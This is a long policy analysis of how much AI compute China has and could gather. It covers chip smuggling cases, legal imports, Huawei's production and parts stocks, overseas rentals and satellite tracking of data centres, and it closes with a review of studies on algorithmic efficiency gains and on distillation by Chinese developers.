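In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, with illegally selling 130 B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips, or roughly 2,500 H100e. In October, federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company, alleging that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. If those servers cost as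 much per H100e as the Supermicro ones, they held about 17,000 H100e, and the case would be the third-largest on Epoch AI's list.

The Supermicro allegations have become somewhat stronger. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the three accused, pleaded guilty in October.

It is still unclear where Megaspeed's chips went, although governments have said much more about the company. The US Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and the Justice Department has taken over a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The company says it takes its obligations seriously and has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. Police in Singapore established that companies under investigation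 had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia. They are still trying to find out whether the servers then went elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place.

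C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched Southeast Asian trade data and found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At the Supermicro price, that is under 1,000 H100e, or about 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the flow, because it counted only chips that the documents mention by name. Any larger total therefore depends heavily on a few big allegations and an assumption about undetected smuggling.

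A newly discovered smuggling case from 2024 or 2025 doesn't necessarily raise the estimated total. It adds to the detected amount, but it also suggests that investigators are finding a larger share of the smuggling. Epoch AI's estimate could stay the same if it had already expected some such cases to surface. The US government still treats smuggling as a problem. In November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

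### Is smuggling too small to matter?

Smuggled compute is modest relative to the world's AI compute and spending. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, when OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100e. At the Supermicro price, 660,000 H100e would have cost about $12 billion over two years. Anthropic spent almost half that on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

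Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of authorised ones. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US$1 billion entered China despite US curbs* reports that Nvidia told Reuters data centres built from smuggled chips are technically and financially inefficient, because it provides service and support only for authorised products. Nvidia has a commercial interest in playing down the trade, but ChinaTalk is also unsure how well other engineers can repair a large cluster without Nvidia's help.

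These are good reasons to think that smuggling won't give China more compute than the US. They are less relevant to a sudden jump, which depends on how much one Chinese project could gain. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about a third of all the compute in China. It is also roughly what xAI had at the time, which was enough to make xAI one of the leading American developers. Smuggled chips would be most of China's compute at the high end of the interval and a useful supplement at the low end.

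### Hidden chips and a state reserve

Smuggled chips that regulators don't know about may already be in use. They sell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and a company that has paid that much has good reason to use them. If so, they already contribute to the models that Chinese companies release, even though they are missing from the count. An American official who learned of them would have to revise the estimate of China's compute, but China's capabilities would be unchanged. Those capabilities would jump only if someone moved the chips from their present work to a single project.

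Reporting on the buyers suggests that the chips are widely scattered. One of the largest known orders, 2,400 chips for $120 million, was for a maker of electrical appliances. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. That is an average of about 3,000 per site, too few for a frontier training run unless a handful of sites get most of the chips or engineers link several sites together. These were only plans, and the companies made them before they had a legal way to buy the chips.

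There is some evidence of state-linked purchases. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips, enough to fill seven servers, between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. Fortune's (2026) overview of smuggling cases mentions suspicions that American technology ends up in supercomputers for nuclear and military simulations. These reports suggest military interest in the chips, but they are not evidence of a central stockpile.

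The methods behind these estimates would be poor at finding such a stockpile. Reporters meet dealers who are looking for customers, but a ministry with its own suppliers would have no reason to advertise. Epoch AI guesses that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass the dealers, or roughly 120,000 H100e at the median. Ordinary companies importing for themselves probably account for much of that.

Beijing could also assemble a reserve later from chips now in private hands. Owning and selling them is legal in China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the government. It would be harder to make A100s, H100s and B200s in servers from several manufacturers work as one cluster without Nvidia's help.

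## Chip counts: stockpiles, overseas rentals and idle hardware

ChinaTalk estimated in spring 2026 that smuggled chips make up only about a sixth of the compute China can use. The rest comes from legal imports, Chinese-made chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimate is a supply-side count, which adds up the compute China gets through every route.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
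|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.345 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The ends of the total range are the sums of the ends of the four ranges above it. That would be right only if the four estimates were all too low or all too high. If their errors are independent, the 90% interval is closer to 2.2 to 4 million.

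A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's models and users need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The two authors compared results only after finishing. However, about 32% of the demand estimate, or about 900,000 H100e, covers surveillance, military-related AI, recommendation systems and unknown uses, for which there is the least evidence. That share could include a state reserve of a few hundred thousand H100e without changing either total.

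According to a Chinese government speech cited by a reader of the supply-side article, the country had 1.59 million petaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second). An H100 performs about one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so the figure would be about 1.6 million H100e if officials count 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if they count 8-bit ones. ChinaTalk estimates that the chips inside China amount to 1.8 million H100e.

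### Legal imports and the chips in Hong Kong

Nvidia and AMD report their sales, so China's legal imports are the easiest chips to count. The main uncertainty is the A100, because Nvidia sold the same version worldwide and ChinaTalk had to estimate China's share. Most of the legally imported chips are already in use. A government could reassign them within weeks, but it would still have to link scattered machines.

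China bought about 1.5 million H20s, three times as many as all its other legally imported AI chips combined. They count as only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) because they do arithmetic slowly. But according to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models. If it is only as good, and each copy of a model needs eight chips, China's H20s could run almost 190,000 copies, compared with the 28,000 implied by their H100e count.

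The H200 is as fast as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Deliveries started soon afterwards. Each company's American licence is thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

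Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November, waiting for Beijing to approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Another source said that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Later that month Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had since stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

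These figures are hard to reconcile. At a guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000 to 96,000 chips. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still owned most of the Hong Kong stock, or Nvidia recorded the sales under another country. The 600,000 figure may also be too high.

If the figure is right, the stock equals a third of all the compute inside China, and Beijing could release it with one decision. The chips would still need servers, buildings and electricity. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, allows three to six months for testing and commissioning new chips.

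Legal imports may also grow through weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with the export rules. If each card were equivalent to a quarter of an H100, the order would add 750,000 H100e, mainly for running models rather than training them.

### Huawei's chips and its stock of parts

Huawei made more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count. By the end of 2025 it had supplied roughly 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, together equal to about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms made the rest. Outsiders take these figures from company reports and are less sure of the chips' speed than of their number.

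Many of these chips contain foreign parts. An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies them with data. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the chips Huawei had supplied by the end of 2025 contained about 1.9 million dies. If all of those came from TSMC, Huawei had about a million TSMC dies left, enough for half a million more 910Cs.

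Memory probably sets a lower cap on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before the US restricted it. Each 910C needs eight stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, then subtracts what Huawei used in 2024 and 2025. That leaves enough for 280,000 chips at the start of 2026, or 430,000 if Huawei saved some of its stock by using smuggled HBM in 2025. Those 430,000 chips would equal about 330,000 H100e.

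If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of the assumed 80%, it could make about 130,000 more chips. A stockpile of parts would be easy to hide because it needs no power or cooling. But the parts can't be used for training until they have been assembled into chips and installed in a data centre, which would probably take several months. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock during 2026.

### Two forecasts for 2026

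Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Its estimate for Nvidia is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured by computing power, Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or about 6% using the top of Epoch AI's interval for Huawei and the bottom of its interval for Nvidia.

There is no full count of the year's shipments yet. A *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips agrees with the forecast, though a company's expectation is weak confirmation. Even if the forecast is far off, Huawei's output would still be well below Nvidia's. To reach 10% of Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to make about 3.9 million chips of the same mix, and Epoch AI can't identify enough memory supply for that many.

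Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, forecast how many chips China would acquire in 2026 from all sources except rentals. His central estimate was the equivalent of 320,000 Nvidia B300s, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e per B300, that is 800,000 H100e, with a range of 375,000 to 1.5 million. He expected 60% of the total to be legally imported H200s, 25% to be Ascends made in China, and the rest to be smuggled chips and Ascends made illegally abroad.

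The forecast total may be about right even though the mix was wrong. The forecast implied about 480,000 imported H200s, but reported deliveries to the mainland suggest tens of thousands. Huawei seems to have made far more than he expected. Epoch AI puts its output at 880,000 H100e, while his forecast would allow at most 320,000, and only if everything except the H200s were Ascends. Adding the Hong Kong stock to Huawei's output gives about 1.5 million, the top of his interval, not counting smuggled chips.

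*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considered a much larger volume of imports, three million H200s in 2026, and concluded that they would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Beijing's import restrictions did much to prevent imports on that scale, but Beijing can lift them.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies can use chips they aren't allowed to buy by renting them in foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks the companies probably prefer such places to the US because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

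Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so King calculates a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King starts with the about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracts, among other deductions, sales to China, sales to companies that don't rent out chips, and the compute that American frontier laboratories use. This leaves about 9 million. Chinese customers couldn't rent all of that without displacing every other customer, and King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

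ChinaTalk built its estimate from individual projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, and then allowed for projects it had not found. Grunewald cites an estimate that the largest ByteDance–Oracle cluster could reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300s in summer 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, nearly as much as King's lower bound for all rentals.

ChinaTalk doubts that China can use chips rented overseas for large-scale training, because of connection delays. A reader replied that distance from China shouldn't matter for training and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. The reader is probably right, since the chips in a cluster exchange most of their data with each other. Alibaba and ByteDance have also trained models abroad, which counts against ChinaTalk's view.

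Rented clusters could therefore serve a frontier project almost at once. They are less useful for a secret or hostile project, because the owner can see how heavily a customer uses the machines and can cut off access. From mid-February 2027, American rules will require licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Chips already installed there may remain available.

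### Finding large sites from above

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. Analysts estimate a site's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements. They then estimate the number of chips by dividing that capacity by the power each chip of the likely type needs, as *Largest AI Data Center* explains. For a few sites, including SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the owner has disclosed the chips.

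Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, through seven high-resolution images. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. An image from June 2025 shows coloured streaks on some of the fans in the first building's cooling towers. Turning blades leave such streaks, so Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with 170 megawatts for computing equipment and about 81,000 H100e.

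Huawei's Horinger data centre had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). That share implies that Colossus 2 had about 1.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's records show that the world's largest AI data centre had about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, a size Horinger reached two years later.

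The method gives early warning of a new site, because Horinger's buildings have taken about two years to go from the start of shell construction to full operation. It is much less useful for working out what is inside. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while OpenAI's data centres, which have more efficient chips, need about 1.1. If Huawei's buildings secretly held chips like OpenAI's, the same power could support about 150,000 H100e. Analysts also can't tell from cooling equipment whether the chips are training a model or serving customers, and they may miss small clusters inside ordinary data centres.

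### Idle data centres

Public evidence of idle AI chips in China is thin. The most specific figure, which Epoch AI uses in its estimates, is a reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the development zone around Horinger. Empty racks offer space and perhaps electricity for chips from elsewhere, such as the stock in Hong Kong, but they aren't evidence of idle chips. Occupancy also doesn't measure how heavily the chips in the other racks are used.

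China has many older buildings that might serve the same purpose. In 2023 it had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). Most of them probably hold ordinary processors for storage, websites or scientific calculations. Converting one for AI would save some construction time, but a dense AI cluster may need new power and cooling equipment, and the operator would still have to obtain AI chips.

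### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

An inventory in H100e adds up peak arithmetic speeds, which chips reach only if data arrives fast enough. Huawei's Ascend 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, because Huawei used a kind of memory that is easier to obtain than HBM. The chip suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text. It is worse at generating the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the model's parameters from memory.

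The size of the gap can depend on the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output of chips with Chinese-made HBM is about 0.5% of Nvidia's output by arithmetic speed but 1.4% by memory bandwidth.

These totals also depend on the number format used to compare chips. Epoch AI compares most chips in 8-bit arithmetic, but it uses 16-bit speeds for the 910C, which doesn't support 8-bit. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles an H100's speed but doesn't speed up a 910C. For a developer who can train in 8-bit, China's 650,000 910Cs would therefore equal about 250,000 H100e instead of 500,000.

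Nvidia usually connects 72 chips so that each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei plans groups of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, but distant chips in groups this large have to share connections, which can slow data exchange. The larger groups could make up for Huawei's weaker chips if engineers keep most data traffic between nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

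Software may reduce usable capacity further. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei engineers present, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, but predicts that developers will train on them at extra cost when they can't get Western ones. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it has trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If the claim is true, software problems no longer rule out large training runs on Chinese chips.

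The effect of spreading chips across many sites is harder to assess. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a data-centre company's blog post, describes a Chinese network that links 40 cities and supposedly achieves 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. The figure means little unless we know the task, since slow links hurt a single training run split between cities far more than independent jobs.

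### Total compute or one large project?

Hidden stocks are very unlikely to reverse the American advantage in total compute. According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, which would be about 15 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Even the top of ChinaTalk's range, with every rented chip included, is less than a third of the American total. Huawei's remaining parts would add about 2%.

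A single project needs far fewer chips than a country has in total. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* pointed out that Huawei had parts for 1.1 million Ascend 910C chips. A training system that used all of them would match the data centre Oracle was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. Huawei has since sold many of those chips to different customers, and nobody has shown that such a large Ascend system would be reliable enough.

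The Hong Kong stock would be a better basis for such a project because the chips are identical and work with Nvidia's software. If final training runs use about 5% of the compute that OpenAI's 1.7 million H100e can supply in a year, they use as much as 340,000 H100e running for three months. A Chinese project that ran all 600,000 H200s for three months would have almost 1.8 times as much compute, if engineers could link the chips efficiently.

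China would need perhaps six to nine months to install the chips and complete the run. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia would ship another 11 to 17 million H100e in that time, much of it to American companies. Colossus 2 alone already has about twice the capacity of the Hong Kong stock. A concentrated Chinese project could therefore surpass an American training run of typical 2025 size, but American developers could use more compute on their next run while committing a much smaller share of their total.

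## Efficiency studies: how much better algorithms can add

Effective compute depends on methods as much as on chips, but better methods don't show up in import records or satellite images. Researchers instead estimate algorithmic progress from AI models, by calculating how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. Their central estimates of this yearly reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 20-fold.

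Suppose a developer trains a model on 30,000 chips for 90 days. A second developer with a method three times as efficient could reach the same capability with 10,000 chips in 90 days, or with 30,000 chips in 30 days. If it used all 30,000 chips for the full 90 days, it would get a result that previously took 90,000 chips over the same period. At the slope used earlier for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), that threefold gain would add about 7 points, which doesn't mean the model would be three times as capable. Frontier models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, so 7 points is about half a year of recent progress.

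The annual rate matters because gains compound. After two years, the original model would require about 3,300 chips if efficiency improved threefold each year, but 300 if it improved tenfold each year, few enough to fit in an ordinary data centre.

### Fitting a curve to past models

The usual historical baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and recorded each one's size, amount of training data, publication date and error when predicting text. They then fitted an equation of this form:

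prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective data)^β

Effective parameters are the model's actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant rate each year, and effective data work the same way. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the models. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2016 model of the same size trained on the same amount of data, the difference counts as an improvement in methods.

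On this measure, the compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000 times, although no pair of models in the data shows a saving that large. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same period and probably contributed more to the models' improvement.

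Developers tended to adopt better methods and larger training runs together, so their effects are hard to separate. The equation also treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's first author, accepts in an essay for Epoch AI that the objection may be devastating. Using updated data, he also gives a wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year.

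Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 tests, using the approach behind the ECI. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in one family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly saving in compute is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 times. The result depends heavily on k. The original Llama family gives 5 times a year, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

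A follower may be more interested in how fast it can match a particular model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. The median reduction was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was 60-fold. The author expects a reduction of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

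A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post objected that the result comes mainly from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for poor methods. If so, the high figure is still useful for estimating how soon a follower could match a wastefully trained model, but it is a poor guide for an efficiently trained one.

### Retraining models with one thing changed

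The alternative is an ablation experiment, in which researchers remove one innovation from a model, retrain it and measure how much more compute it needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues did this with small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, processes all the words of a passage together, whereas the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design processes them one after another.

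Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate savings, including the one from switching from LSTM to transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Even with published estimates for other innovations, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

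They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a moderate error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extending both trends to about 10^22 operations, roughly the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, known as Chinchilla scaling, multiplies this by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by another 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year since 2012. However, the LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^22 operations, so a small error in the slope of a trend would change the total a lot.

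Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also varied the data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of recipe and data. Compared with the 2019 versions, the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 per year. As in the ablations, the combined gain is well below the product of the separate gains, 44.

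| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Curve through 231 models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Curve through combined test scores | 6× | 1–50× (across Llama families) |
| MIRI | Compute to match a fixed capability | 20× | 2–200× (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated to about 10^22 operations | 2.1× | – |
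| Patel and Han | Retraining at small scale | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× (one standard deviation) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's judgement) | All evidence, including later training stages | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

Patel and Han's narrow interval covers only the noise in their own experiments. They didn't test synthetic data or new sources of text, and they expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. Retraining studies generally measure only the changes researchers thought to test, at model sizes they had the compute to train, while curve fits include the effects of everything that changed, including data and tuning for particular benchmarks. The retraining results are therefore better read as a rough lower bound than as a refutation of the higher figures.

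Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known estimates of algorithmic progress of 3 to 4 times a year measure different things. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which found that the price of a given test performance falls 5 to 10 times a year and attributed a factor of about 3 to algorithms. That factor reflects savings in running models, which the first paper attributes mostly to distillation.

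### Reasoning and extra computation at answer time

Most of these measures miss much of the progress since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers use reinforcement learning to reward steps that lead to correct results. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. An estimate based only on initial training would have shown no progress across these models in 18 months.

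Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calculates that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much initial training to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science questions. Across several tests and models, the multiple was roughly 10, within a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to training compute.

Part of the gain comes from using more compute to run the model. Epoch AI compared versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed about half the improvement to the new training and half to longer thinking, which made the model write 10 to 20 times as much text per answer. A country short of chips could use such a model for a few important problems, but it could complete far fewer tasks at once. China's large stock of H20 chips, which run trained models well, would help.

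The benefit also varies by subject. Mathematics scores improved greatly because a computer can check the answers during training, while scores for creative writing and for identifying where a photograph was taken barely improved. About a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed no improvement.

### Large steps and small ones

A curve with a constant growth rate will look smooth even if the underlying progress was uneven. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the transformer's effect separately, they found an efficiency gain of 7.2 times, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This was about a fifth of all the progress in the period they studied, or nearly two years' worth. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much larger share to the transformer, 72% of their total on a logarithmic scale, and 88% to the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together.

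Much of the transformer's gain came after 2017, as developers built larger models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage at about 77 times for the training runs of 2017 and several times that for those of 2023. Reasoning looks more like a sudden step, since it gave perhaps a tenfold gain with little extra training compute. By contrast, the data gains that Patel and Han report came largely from better filtering of web text over several years.

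So a rival's methods usually improve in small steps, with an occasional large one. Two large steps in seven years are too few to predict when the next will come, but a government can't rule out a tenfold gain.

### Who benefits from scale

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that algorithmic progress since 2012 might multiply effective compute, the amount older methods would need for the same result, by only about 20 for a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, compared with 3,360 for a run of about 10^22. On average over that range, the multiplier grows about 2.3 times with each tenfold increase in compute. If future methods behaved similarly, a leader with ten times its rival's compute would gain 2.3 times as much from them. Its lead in effective compute, relative to today's methods, would grow from tenfold to 23-fold even if both countries adopted every innovation on the same day.

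This advantage may be smaller in practice. Changes made to the transformer after 2017 seemed to help equally at every model size Gundlach and colleagues tested. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale. If Patel and Han are right about filtering, some data improvements help small models most.

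Scale may matter more for discovery. A method that helps only in large runs can look unimpressive in a small test, and a developer short of chips might discard it. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2, released in 2019. Small tests can also make a method look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that worked at small scale and failed at large scale.

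But large experiments aren't always necessary. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of under 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models, by comparing how fast each design improved with size. They already knew which design to test, whereas a laboratory looking for the next one has many candidates. Data filters are easier to search for, because researchers can train small models on different selections of text and compare the results.

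Large algorithmic discoveries have mostly come from developers with plenty of compute. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer, the modern scaling laws and reasoning models. DeepSeek has contributed important savings, including a more compact working memory for models and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Epoch AI suggests that a shortage of chips encourages such work, and that a risky experiment wastes less if it fails when training runs are small. A Chinese developer could make a large discovery, but savings like DeepSeek's seem more likely.

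### How methods reach rivals

The simplest way for a rival to learn of a better algorithm is through publication, and often part of the description is enough. When DeepMind presented its protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, outsiders learned the general design but few details. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold. It used perhaps half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 and scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

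Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change employers. This probably favours the United States, because most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

Independent discovery can make secrecy irrelevant. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major laboratory was publishing research on extra computation at answer time by mid-2024, before o1 appeared. Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

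Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each period on tests chosen for that period. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1, 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 6 months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues treat Claude Opus 4.5 as the start of the period of AI agents. These times reflect both the spread of methods and growth in the followers' own compute, and developers can tune models for public tests. Cloutier and colleagues prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

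### Distillation by Chinese developers

Distillation gives a follower some of a stronger model's capability without revealing the method that produced it. It's also normal practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Fortune says the line between an attack and standard industry practice is hard to draw.

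Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down Anthropic's total into over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek.

If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), as the researcher Nathan Lambert suggests, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, Moonshot 34 billion and DeepSeek 1.5 billion. By comparison, DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distill its own R1 model into smaller ones. MiniMax and Moonshot would have had plenty of material for the later stages of training, but DeepSeek's alleged total looks too small to explain much of its progress, unless the company targeted its questions very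 well or had other sources.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat comparable models while using a sixth as many training tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result. Smaller distilled models retain less of the original model's ability. On a science test where R1 scored 71.5%, its distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI adds that a follower would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning ability.

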